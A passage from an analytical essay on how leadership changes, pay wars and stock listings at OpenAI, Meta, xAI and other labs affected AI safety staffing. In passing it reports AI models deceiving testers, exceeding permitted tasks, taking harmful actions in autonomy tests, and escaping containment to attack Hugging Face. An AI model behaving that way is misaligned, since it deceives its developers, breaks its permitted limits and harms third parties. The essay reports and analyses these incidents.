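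It also fits what is known about the people who made the decisions. Murati and McGrew were at OpenAI before the crisis, so the refusals did not depend on bringing in new executives. Murati apparently had serious doubts about how Altman ran the company. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo against Altman had come from her. Yet she took part in denying chips to OpenAI's main team for controlling superintelligence.

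If the team was refused chips because it had lost an advocate, leaders' beliefs mattered, but only when combined with influence. A successor as worried as Sutskever might have kept the team supplied if they also had his standing, but without it might have made the same requests and been refused.

Any before-and-after comparison should also start when Sutskever stopped working, six months before Jakub Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist in May 2024. Starting in May would put those six months in the "before" period, much as July is the wrong starting date for Fidji Simo's exit. Superalignment closed within days of the formal handover, so hardly any of its decline happened under Pachocki.

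### OpenAI's account

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the pledge, but Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to grow to "match the stakes of each new model". Their plan put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories for controlling future ones. In late May the company formed a new safety committee.

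This suggests a disagreement that the usual contrast between "worried" and "unworried" leaders leaves out. A leader can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that experiments on today's models are the best way to prevent it. Such a leader might move chips from Superalignment to model testing without changing the total safety allocation. But testing a model is also part of getting it ready to sell, so this approach to safety is convenient for a company in a hurry. The budget alone would not be enough to determine whether Altman and Brockman held this view because of the evidence or because it was convenient.

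Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety and that other teams were doing some of the research previously done by groups it had closed (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026)). His total agrees with Parmy Olson's rough count from March 2026. The groups Kolter listed include people who build guardrails, evaluate models, write rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations. This broad definition helps explain why both totals are far higher than the earlier counts.

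Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, took a harsher view. He told Bloomberg that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, "wanted significant resources to be spent on safety", whereas "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn't" (Fortune (2024)). Hinton knew Sutskever well but did not work at OpenAI, so his opinion is informed but is not evidence of what happened to the chips.

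### How far to trust the witnesses

Sutskever's statements about leaving don't support Hinton's version. His farewell message in May 2024 expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". In his deposition, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He did testify in 2026 that Superalignment had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

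However, polite farewells from employees leaving OpenAI in early 2024 are weak evidence. Kahn reports that the company's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' shares if they criticized it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would fix it. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" deserves more weight than friendly messages from the same period, because departing employees risked losing money if they criticized the company.

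Sutskever had mixed incentives when he later testified. He runs a competing company, but at the time of the trial he also owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman therefore went against a large financial interest.

The number of witnesses can be misleading too. Suppose a source had an 80 percent chance of reporting worse access after November if the loss of Sutskever was to blame, and a 30 percent chance if ordinary scarcity was. One such report would multiply the odds in favor of the Sutskever explanation over scarcity by about 2.7. Five independent reports would multiply them by about 135. But Kahn's sources all knew the same small team, which had about 25 members when it closed. They had probably discussed the problem with each other for months. If they were all repeating one shared impression, the right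 factor is much closer to 2.7.

Sutskever's 52-page memo has the same weakness, because much of it depended on what Murati had told him or sent him. One section accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had never spoken to that colleague and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". David Schizer, a law professor and Musk's expert on charities, later told the jury that a board could not accept a release without safety review. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events, so it is not evidence that those events happened.

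Memory is also a problem, so a news report from the same week is a better guide to dates than sworn testimony given two years later. The Mendocino Voice's account of testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, puts the end of Superalignment in late 2024, but Kahn had reported its closure that May. Either Campbell or the reporter presumably merged two events, which is easy to do after 18 months. The mistake matters here because late 2024 would place the closure after the funding round instead of before it.

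The trial was unlikely to settle the question of the chips. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge said the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but it did so because Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't show that the jurors believed OpenAI's account of its priorities.

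### The autumn of 2024

Departures continued after Superalignment closed. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, the number of AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16. He told Fortune (2024) that the exits were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Steady departures over several months look more like a response to the company's general direction than to one bad decision or product launch. But a single shock in November could also have produced this pattern, since people take different lengths of time to find another job.

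Murati and McGrew left in September, within days of the news that OpenAI planned to remove its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. OpenAI had closed the Superalignment team four months earlier, so there were no later requests for chips to show whether these two executives' views had been the main obstacle. If they had been, the team's requests should have done better under their successors.

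In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI. Press reports described terms that let them ask for their money back if the company did not change its corporate form within two years. OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Also in October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, and she resigned.

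A chip shortage is a poor explanation for this closure, because the team studied and advised on the risks of AGI, which took very few chips. Campbell testified that the team was particularly worried about a small number of companies controlling too much of AI. Managers trying to raise billions to build such a company might have found that awkward, but there is no direct evidence that they closed the team because of it. Another possible explanation is the departure of Brundage, who wanted more independence and freedom to publish, since teams often don't survive the loss of their founder. The Next Web reports that OpenAI broke up a third group, Preparedness, in 2026.

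Campbell described a longer change, from a company focused on research to one focused on products. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI needed huge amounts of computing power but said OpenAI's mission did not necessarily need it. If she is right, the company could have chosen to be smaller, and its need for capital resulted partly from its leaders' decisions. Twitter's case was similarly complicated, because its owner helped cause the loss of revenue that followed.

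### The five questions

The crisis of November 2023 produced two changes of leadership that could have affected Superalignment, and they score slightly differently.

| Question | Most of the board | Chief scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Did the old and new leaders differ in their stated beliefs about catastrophe? | Probably | Unclear |
| Did the leader control the budget? | Only indirectly | Had influence over it |
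| Was the timing unrelated to business? | No | No |
| Did nothing else happen in the window? | No | No |
| Did anyone measure safety effort the same way before and after? | No | No |

The leaders' beliefs about AI risk are hard to score. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, but a newcomer to the subject could be just as frightened. Sutskever's views were on record in the pledge, while Pachocki, who replaced him as chief scientist, seems to have said much less in public before taking over. Altman had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023, so a researcher who relied on public statements would place him close to Sutskever. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes" were out of step with much of traditional AI safety, but that was more than two years after the crisis,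 too late to count.

OpenAI could still answer the last question. It set computing budgets every quarter, and executives passed their refusals on to the team, so there may well be records of both. A useful release would list every research team's budget and flex requests from July 2023 to May 2024, with the amount approved and the reason for each refusal. Suppose the company turned down 40 percent of Superalignment's requests before November and 80 percent afterwards. If the rate for other research teams rose from 30 to 70 percent over the same months, a company-wide squeeze on computing would account for the whole increase. If their rate stayed at 30 percent, the cause would have to be specific to Superalignment, such as Sutskever's absence or a lower opinion of the team's work. Leike's departure for Anthropic that May makes comparisons between the two labs harder, but it would not affect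 this one, because all the teams belonged to OpenAI.

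## The 2025 bidding war for researchers

In 2025 AI labs began to compete as hard for researchers as for chips, and the competition led to leadership changes at two of them. Meta, which made many of the biggest offers, put a new hire in charge of its AI research. Safe Superintelligence, the startup that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, lost its chief executive to Meta.

### The offers

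Meta began bidding after its Llama 4 models got a lukewarm reception in April 2025. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) describes how Mark Zuckerberg asked for advice from Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Wang sent back a long memo whose first principle was that a lab needs outstanding researchers more than it needs a lot of them.

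Meta's exact offers to researchers are not public. In June, Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million (Nolan, 2025, *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, disputed this (The Decoder, 2025). He told employees that $100 million was the total pay in some offers, not a signing bonus, according to a Wired report cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Fortune (2025) reported packages of up to $300 million over four years, and one of $200 million for Ruoming Pang, formerly of Apple. *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* notes that Meta also disputes the $300 million figure.

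Few people moved. Meta hired four senior OpenAI researchers in a single week in June and perhaps ten of OpenAI's top people in all, less than 0.6 percent of a staff that had passed 1,700 the previous September. The bidding probably had a bigger effect on the pay of everyone who stayed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff in a message quoted by Quartz that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and assured them that management was not sitting idle. Other labs hired people away from Meta and from each other, which pushed pay up further, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

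The bidding war has no clear start or end. Before Meta's hiring spree, OpenAI was already offering retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra equity, to researchers whom Safe Superintelligence wanted to hire. Google DeepMind was reportedly holding some departing researchers to contracts that barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full salary. Nolan (2025) reports both practices in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. In August 2026, Luke Metz joined Meta after leaving OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines and then returning to OpenAI, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Any lab that changed leaders after the middle of 2025 did so during the bidding war.

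### How pay changes safety share

The rising cost of researchers can shrink a safety team even if nobody at the lab has changed their mind about safety. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 40 of them in safety, and each researcher costs $1 million a year. The going rate then rises to $1.6 million.

| What happens | Safety staff | Capabilities staff | Safety share of staff | Safety share of payroll |
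|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 40 | 960 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's pay rises and both budgets stay fixed | 25 | 600 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's pay rises, and the lab adds money only to keep its capabilities staff | 25 | 960 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Pay rises only for capabilities staff, and the lab keeps them all | 40 | 960 | 4.0% | 2.5% |

In the second row, the safety team loses 15 people and its share of the payroll stays the same. The last row may be closest to 2025, because the largest reported offers went to people who build models. In that row, the safety team loses nobody, but its share drops by more than a third.

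The third row is the difficult case for a study of beliefs. The safety budget stays at $40 million while the lab spends another $576 million on capabilities researchers. A leader more worried about safety might have increased both budgets. Two leaders with very different beliefs could run their labs identically until pay jumps, and only then make different choices. The equation in the first section adds the effect of beliefs to the effect of business, so it would not capture this case, where the effect of beliefs depends on the size of the shock.

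Rivals can also hire the safety staff away. Figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which Nolan's article on Anthropic cites, show that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, against 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. At those rates, a team of 30 recent hires would keep 24 members at Anthropic and about 20 at OpenAI. SignalFire did not report safety researchers separately, and they may behave differently. Some engineers seem to have chosen Anthropic because of its commitment to safety, so a lab's losses depend partly on what people think of its leaders. (When the safety staff of one lab join another, they also distort any comparison between the two.)

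Finally, a hiring spree would increase both total staff and payroll at most labs. But in October 2025, Meta cut 600 jobs from its superintelligence division while it continued to recruit star researchers. A team that escaped the cuts would have become a larger share of the staff but a smaller share of the payroll, because of the new recruits' pay packages.

### Whom did Wang replace?

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and made Wang its chief AI officer. In a memo that Fortune (2025) quotes, Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division included the teams that built Meta's models and AI products, its long-term research lab FAIR, and a new group to develop the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, would run products and applied research alongside Wang.

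Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, but now reported to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). In November he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company that would partner with Meta (Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025)).

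LeCun was one of the best-known skeptics of catastrophic risk in the field. In 2024 he wrote that researchers needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat before working out how to control AI much smarter than people. *Meta’s star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup* includes the remark. Wang, by contrast, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, three months before joining Meta, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They warned that rogue actors could use AI to cause catastrophes and that developers could lose control of systems that improve themselves.

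So this looks like a change toward a more worried leader, which is rare among these cases. But much of what *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends is deterrence between governments, and a person can believe in that without wanting to hire more safety researchers. A more serious problem is that LeCun was not really Wang's predecessor. He was a prestigious scientist who worked on alternatives to the kind of model that Meta was selling. Cox was closer to being the executive whose authority Wang took over, and comparing the two would require statements Cox made about catastrophe before June 2025.

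Wang's most striking warning came in November 2026, 17 months into the job. After the announcement of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. The warning came too late to count as a belief from before the leadership change.

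Zuckerberg's reasons for choosing Wang also matter, because companies often pick a leader for the policies they expect that leader to adopt. Zuckerberg says he wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs, and that he had admired Wang as an entrepreneur for years. There is no sign that he wanted someone worried about catastrophe. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he finds it "surprising" that AI developers talk so much about doom. If Wang's worries played no part in Zuckerberg's choice, that removes one source of confounding. They would have played an indirect part if researchers prefer to work for leaders who take the risks seriously, because the worries would then have helped make Wang a good recruiter.

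### Meta's safety work under Wang

In October 2025, four months after Wang arrived, Meta laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams. Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff that Meta was replacing case-by-case manual reviews with a more automated process (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). The 600 cuts in Wang's own division came the same week, according to Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025).

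Protti, not the new AI chief Wang, announced the risk cuts, and the staff affected mostly checked that Meta's products complied with its legal and regulatory duties. Their work was closer to that of the product ethics teams Meta had broken up in 2022 and 2023 than to research on catastrophic risk, so the cuts should not be recorded as Wang cutting safety research. The 2025 field survey put the number of technical safety staff in Meta's superintelligence group at five. Counting everyone with "risk" in their job title would have shown a loss at least twenty times that number. It is not known how many of the 600 were safety researchers.

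The published evidence from 2026 suggests that Meta is doing more work on catastrophic risk. On April 8 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, along with a stricter version of its rules for dangerous models. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the rules now cover loss of control as well as chemical, biological and cyber risks, and Meta promises a safety report with each major model.

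The first of these, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, runs to more than 150 pages. Two teams wrote it, one for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and another for AI security. They judged that the model probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and that the risk was "moderate or lower" with them. They also reported that in one test of autonomous behavior, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. The same teams published a second report in July, on Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta, 2026).

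This much testing takes people, so the number doing it has probably grown since the survey counted five. The reports name teams but don't give their sizes. Test scores don't measure effort either. A lab might triple its safety staff and still release a model that behaves worse than the last one, because the new model can do more.

Wang's beliefs are one explanation for the new rules and reports. There are at least three others.

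In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. Seven months after the law passed, Meta added loss of control to its own framework. Both the law and Meta's new framework also deal with whistleblowers.

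A model too weak to help anyone build a biological weapon doesn't need safeguards against that use. Muse Spark was much more capable than Llama 4, so even a skeptical leader who followed the old rules might have had to add safeguards.

Meta had just hired people from labs where long safety reports were normal. These recruits may have brought the practice with them, in which case the bidding war improved Meta's safety reporting.

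Meta also had a framework before Wang arrived, which followed from commitments it signed in May 2024, when LeCun was chief scientist. To separate Wang's influence from the law's, a researcher could cross out every promise in the new framework that SB 53 requires, then any others that follow from the 2024 commitments. The remaining promises would be better evidence about the people in charge, although a company can also promise more than the law requires because it expects stricter laws.

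### Who paid for safety at Meta?

Unusually, Meta has set out in writing who controls the resources. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the chief AI officer must make sure the Director of Alignment and Risk has enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". The director runs the risk assessments and reports to the chief AI officer, who also approves model releases.

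The rule sets no minimum, and it makes one person responsible for both sides of the tradeoff. At the end of 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn that the next model "has to work". By Wang's account, she said failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". An executive under that pressure has a reason to allocate chips to the model, no matter how worried they are.

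Zuckerberg controls Meta's total spending. Meta spent $72.2 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, and as of October 2026 it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion that year. Safety researchers cost little by comparison. Fifty of them at $1 million a year each would cost $50 million a year, less than the $75 million a year for a single four-year, $300 million package. High pay might force a small lab to choose between safety and capabilities researchers, but Meta could afford both.

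Wang and Zuckerberg describe the danger differently. Zuckerberg's essay makes "balance of power" the foundation of safety and proposes to give everyone access to superintelligence. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that this treats safety as a matter of who has the technology rather than whether anyone can control it. It also argues that Zuckerberg has no answer to a disaster that leaves no second chance, such as an engineered pandemic. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. If Zuckerberg's views limited how far Meta's safety work grew, measuring that work against Wang's views would understate what a worried leader with full control might do.

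Their stated priorities do overlap. In November 2026 Wang cited two examples of good leadership: Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to go to customers instead of AI that improves itself. A company with a popular new product would also want to give customers most of its computing power. Meta's Muse app had been downloaded more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks that September, and serving those users required chips.

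Later comparisons are even harder. By July 2026 Meta was laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce (Logothetis, *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI*). The smaller workforce would by itself raise the safety share. In June Dawn Song had become Meta's vice president of AI research (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). Song soon joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in calling on the US government to develop a way to slow AI development. A rise in Meta's safety work after that summer could be partly due to Song as well as Wang.

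### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build one product, a safe superintelligence. A year later investors valued it at $32 billion, though it had nothing to sell. Gross, the chief executive, left on June 29, 2025, after weeks of reports that Zuckerberg was trying to hire him (Zeff, 2025, *Ilya Sutskever will lead Safe Superintelligence following his CEO’s exit*). Sutskever took over and Levy became president. Meta also got a stake in Gross's venture capital business, according to CTech's *I expect miracles*.

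| Question | Meta, 2025 | Safe Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the old and new leaders differ in their stated beliefs about catastrophe? | Yes for LeCun and Wang, unclear for Cox and Wang | Unclear |
| Did the leader control the budget? | Yes, within Zuckerberg's limits | Probably |
| Was the timing unrelated to business? | No | No |
| Did nothing else happen in the window? | No | No |
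| Did anyone measure safety effort the same way before and after? | No | No |

The third answer for Safe Superintelligence needs explaining because the startup's own business didn't cause Gross to leave. Meta's models had disappointed, and it went looking for executives. From the startup's point of view, this was close to chance. But Gross could have refused, as others did, and his decision may have reflected his private view of the startup's prospects. The offers that drew him away were also raising the market pay of every researcher the startup employed.

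Sutskever had publicly stated his fears long before he took over. Gross had said less, but he had helped found a company devoted to the same problem, so their views may not have differed much. Sutskever may not have gained much power either, since he was a founder and the company's best-known scientist from the start.

The lab's safety share is nearly meaningless in any case. If all work toward safe superintelligence counts as safety, the share was 100 percent under both Gross and Sutskever, regardless of what either did. A narrower definition would count only research on controlling or testing models and exclude work that makes them more capable. Applying it would require project records, and the lab publishes almost nothing.

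Those records would be unusually useful because Safe Superintelligence had no customers, which removes the common rival explanation that a sales boom or slump moved researchers onto other work. The bidding war could still affect the company by raising its payroll. If a startup has $2 billion and spends $200 million a year on pay and $200 million on chips, its money lasts five years. If pay doubles, the money lasts three years and four months. A founder in that position might drop the slowest research first, which at a lab with this mission could well be the safety work.

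## Fundraising, stock listings and reorganizations in 2026

Safe Superintelligence needed investors even though it had no customers. The larger labs needed them too, and in 2026 several prepared to raise money from the public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, Anthropic filed in October, and Elon Musk merged xAI with his rocket company, SpaceX, which he planned to list. That year, OpenAI also reorganized its safety teams, xAI lost the co-founder who led its safety work, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Google DeepMind, whose parent company has been publicly traded since 2004, got a new head after falling behind its rivals.

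Altman and Musk stayed in charge of OpenAI and xAI throughout, so the leadership changes there were at lower levels. Anthropic didn't change leaders.

| Question | OpenAI, July | xAI, February | Google DeepMind, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the old and new leaders differ in their stated beliefs about catastrophe? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Same leader |
| Did the leader control the budget? | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
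| Was the timing unrelated to business? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No change to date |
| Did nothing else happen in the window? | No | No | No | No |
| Did anyone measure safety effort the same way before and after? | No | No | No | Not yet |

### How a listing can affect safety work

An upcoming stock listing gives a lab a reason to trim teams that bring in no revenue, but it also attracts lawyers and regulators, who can discourage such cuts. The Next Web reported that forty-two state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI and served a subpoena shortly after its confidential filing. A company that expects such attention might hire more safety staff than its leaders would otherwise want.

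Listings also affect when people quit. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some Google engineers rushed to join labs that had not yet gone public because they hoped the shares would make them rich. Safety researchers who already hold such shares have a reason to stay until they can sell them. Few resignations in the year before a listing are therefore weak evidence that these researchers are content, and a wave of resignations afterwards may reflect complaints that are two years old.

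The shock has no single date, either. OpenAI had filed by July, but in April Bloomberg was already linking the company's management changes to a possible listing. A researcher who used the filing date as the start would count several months of preparation as part of the "before" period. And since a lab's leaders decide whether to list, they are partly responsible for the pressure that follows, just as Twitter's leaders were partly responsible for its loss of advertisers.

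### OpenAI: the same chief executive, a new safety structure

| 2026 | Safety work | Business and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Mission Alignment team closes, and Dylan Scandinaro arrives from Anthropic to run Preparedness | |
| March and April | OpenAI starts a fellowship for outside safety researchers | Staff hear that they should avoid "side quests", and several executives leave |
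| July | Johannes Heidecke leaves, and safety and research merge under Mia Glaese | OpenAI has filed for a listing, and its models have recently attacked another company |
| End of July | Preparedness closes, according to a report that OpenAI disputes | |
| August | OpenAI slows work on its next model because of its hacking ability | Annualized revenue passes $40 billion |
| September | OpenAI shelves a model after alignment tests | |
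| October | OpenAI fires three safety researchers | |

OpenAI's upcoming stock listing was a more abrupt change than its sales growth, which shows little sign of a shock. The $40 billion figure from The Next Web is about three times the $13 billion that Epoch AI reported for August 2025, so revenue was growing at almost exactly its usual rate.

OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, a seven-person team led by Joshua Achiam, after 16 months. Fidji Simo's order to avoid side quests came a month later, so it can't have caused the closure, but both could have come from the same wish to concentrate on the main products. By August Altman was giving staff the same instruction. The instruction applied well beyond safety, since OpenAI also shut down Sora, its video app. People outside safety also left, including the product chief, the head of Sora and a senior technologist for business customers, who all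 left on the same day in April. The chief revenue officer announced her exit in August after eight months.

The stock listing explains this pattern better than a turn against safety does. If Altman had come to think that warnings of catastrophe were overblown, he would have had no particular reason to close a video app as well. But a lab that wants to look focused can still choose which projects to treat as distractions, and its leader's beliefs may influence that choice.

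### Does moving safety into research weaken it?

Heidecke had run OpenAI's safety systems group since 2024. When he left in July, research chief Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

Chen argued that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, instead of checking a model just before release. According to The Next Web, critics said that a safety team reporting to a research executive has less independence and less power to delay a product, because that executive is also responsible for releasing models.

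OpenAI's behavior over the next two months was a partial test. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

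The decision to shelve the model supports Chen's case, since critics had warned that the new structure would make such decisions less likely. It would be stronger support if safety had conflicted with profit, but a skeptical chief executive who cared only about the share price might have made the same decision. By August OpenAI was earning more from businesses than from ChatGPT, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to deceive it or exceed its instructions. A second embarrassing incident shortly before the listing could also have cost OpenAI far more than a late release.

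The delay was also fairly short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). A better test of the critics' argument would be a model that customers badly want and only the safety staff want to hold back.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The reported closure came weeks after a breakout, undetected for months, in which models under test reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open-source AI.

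OpenAI denies closing the team. A spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI all report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story, which describes a similar arrangement, with separate senior people responsible for separate risks. OpenAI and the newspaper mainly disagree about whether to call this a team.

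Nobody seems to have lost a job in the reorganization, so if everyone kept doing the same work, the number of people working on safety stayed the same. Without job losses, the reorganization can't have saved much money, which counts against the simplest version of the listing explanation, that OpenAI was cutting costs before going public. OpenAI was also planning to almost double its workforce that year. The listing could still have been a reason for the reorganization, because a company can want a tidier organization chart before it lists without wanting to spend less.

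The split could still affect how much influence the work has. Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. Under the old structure, he could have told the company that a model looked acceptable on each risk separately but worrying overall. Jain could now do that if all the risk leaders report to her, but she also manages the rest of safety. On the other hand, product staff can easily ignore a central team's warnings, and may find it harder to ignore specialists who sit beside the engineers.

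In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company calls critical. The decision came only days after the reported split, so staff probably did much of the testing under the old structure. It therefore doesn't show either that the new arrangement works or that the company is worse off without its old team.

### Three dismissals

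On October 9, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluation group METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

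Losing three of the roughly 200 people who work on safety at OpenAI would lower a monthly headcount by only about 1.5 percent. The damage could be much larger if the rest became more careful about what they told outside evaluators, and that change would not show up in any count of staff, papers or chips.

The coming listing is another possible motive. Companies usually tighten their control of information before they sell shares, which could make managers stricter about leaks from any department, though there is no direct evidence that this happened here. One check would be to compare how OpenAI treated employees outside safety who broke the same rules. If it fired a product engineer for a similar breach, the researchers' safety work probably had little to do with their firing. The researchers' version would be more believable if the engineer got only a warning.

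None of these events can be used to cleanly isolate the effect of a leadership change at OpenAI. The safety systems team reported to Altman, so Heidecke ran it but didn't have the final say on its budget. Glaese and Jain may be more or less worried about catastrophe than Heidecke was. To find out, a researcher would need comparable statements that all three made before July, and even then Altman's views could matter more than theirs.

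### xAI: a merger in the same fortnight

Jimmy Ba left xAI in February, during a sudden acceleration in departures from the lab. Three of its 12 founders left between the middle of 2024 and the end of 2025, and three more left in about three weeks at the start of 2026. One of those three, Greg Yang, left for medical reasons. According to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026), at least six other researchers left around the same time.

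Musk had just merged xAI with SpaceX and reportedly hoped to take the combined company public as early as June. He presented the merger as a step toward data centers in space. Skeptics pointed out that it also gave xAI a way to pay for its chips and electricity. The merger turned xAI from its founders' own company into one division of a much bigger business, and some founders may have left for that reason alone.

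Staff also reportedly disagreed about the pace of product development, and the lab's "companion" chatbots had disappointed Musk. Late in 2025, users of the social network X had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and had flooded the site with them. Governments around the world began to look into it. The scandal could have made a safety leader lose his standing, or convinced him that the company would not listen. It could equally have led xAI to do more safety work whoever was in charge, since regulators were demanding changes.

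Parmy Olson counted two or three safety staff at xAI in March, a month after Ba left. No comparable earlier count exists, so it is unknown whether the number had fallen.

The small number is more informative about Musk. He had warned for years that AI could threaten civilization, yet the lab he controlled had almost no full-time safety researchers, though some of its engineers may have worked on safety part of the time. Anyone who predicted xAI's safety share from his public fears would have been badly wrong.

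### Who gained power at Google DeepMind?

On August 5 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would give up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its operations as a senior vice president. In a memo that Google published, Sundar Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of frontier research, Gemini model development, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

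Kavukcuoglu gained the most power on paper. Pichai probably gained some too, because the lab no longer has its own chief executive and its head reports directly to him. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* describes the overhaul as a shift of power from London to California that strengthened co-founder Sergey Brin. Google disputes this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep its own leadership and research freedom, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London.

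The leadership change may have been smaller than it looked. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Hassabis's farewell memo supports this, since he wrote that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". One engineer told Nolan that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. If so, August is the wrong starting date for a before-and-after comparison, just as May 2024 was for Ilya Sutskever. Kavukcuoglu's move to California in 2025 might be a better starting point, but only records of who approved budgets could settle it.

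### Why Hassabis stepped aside

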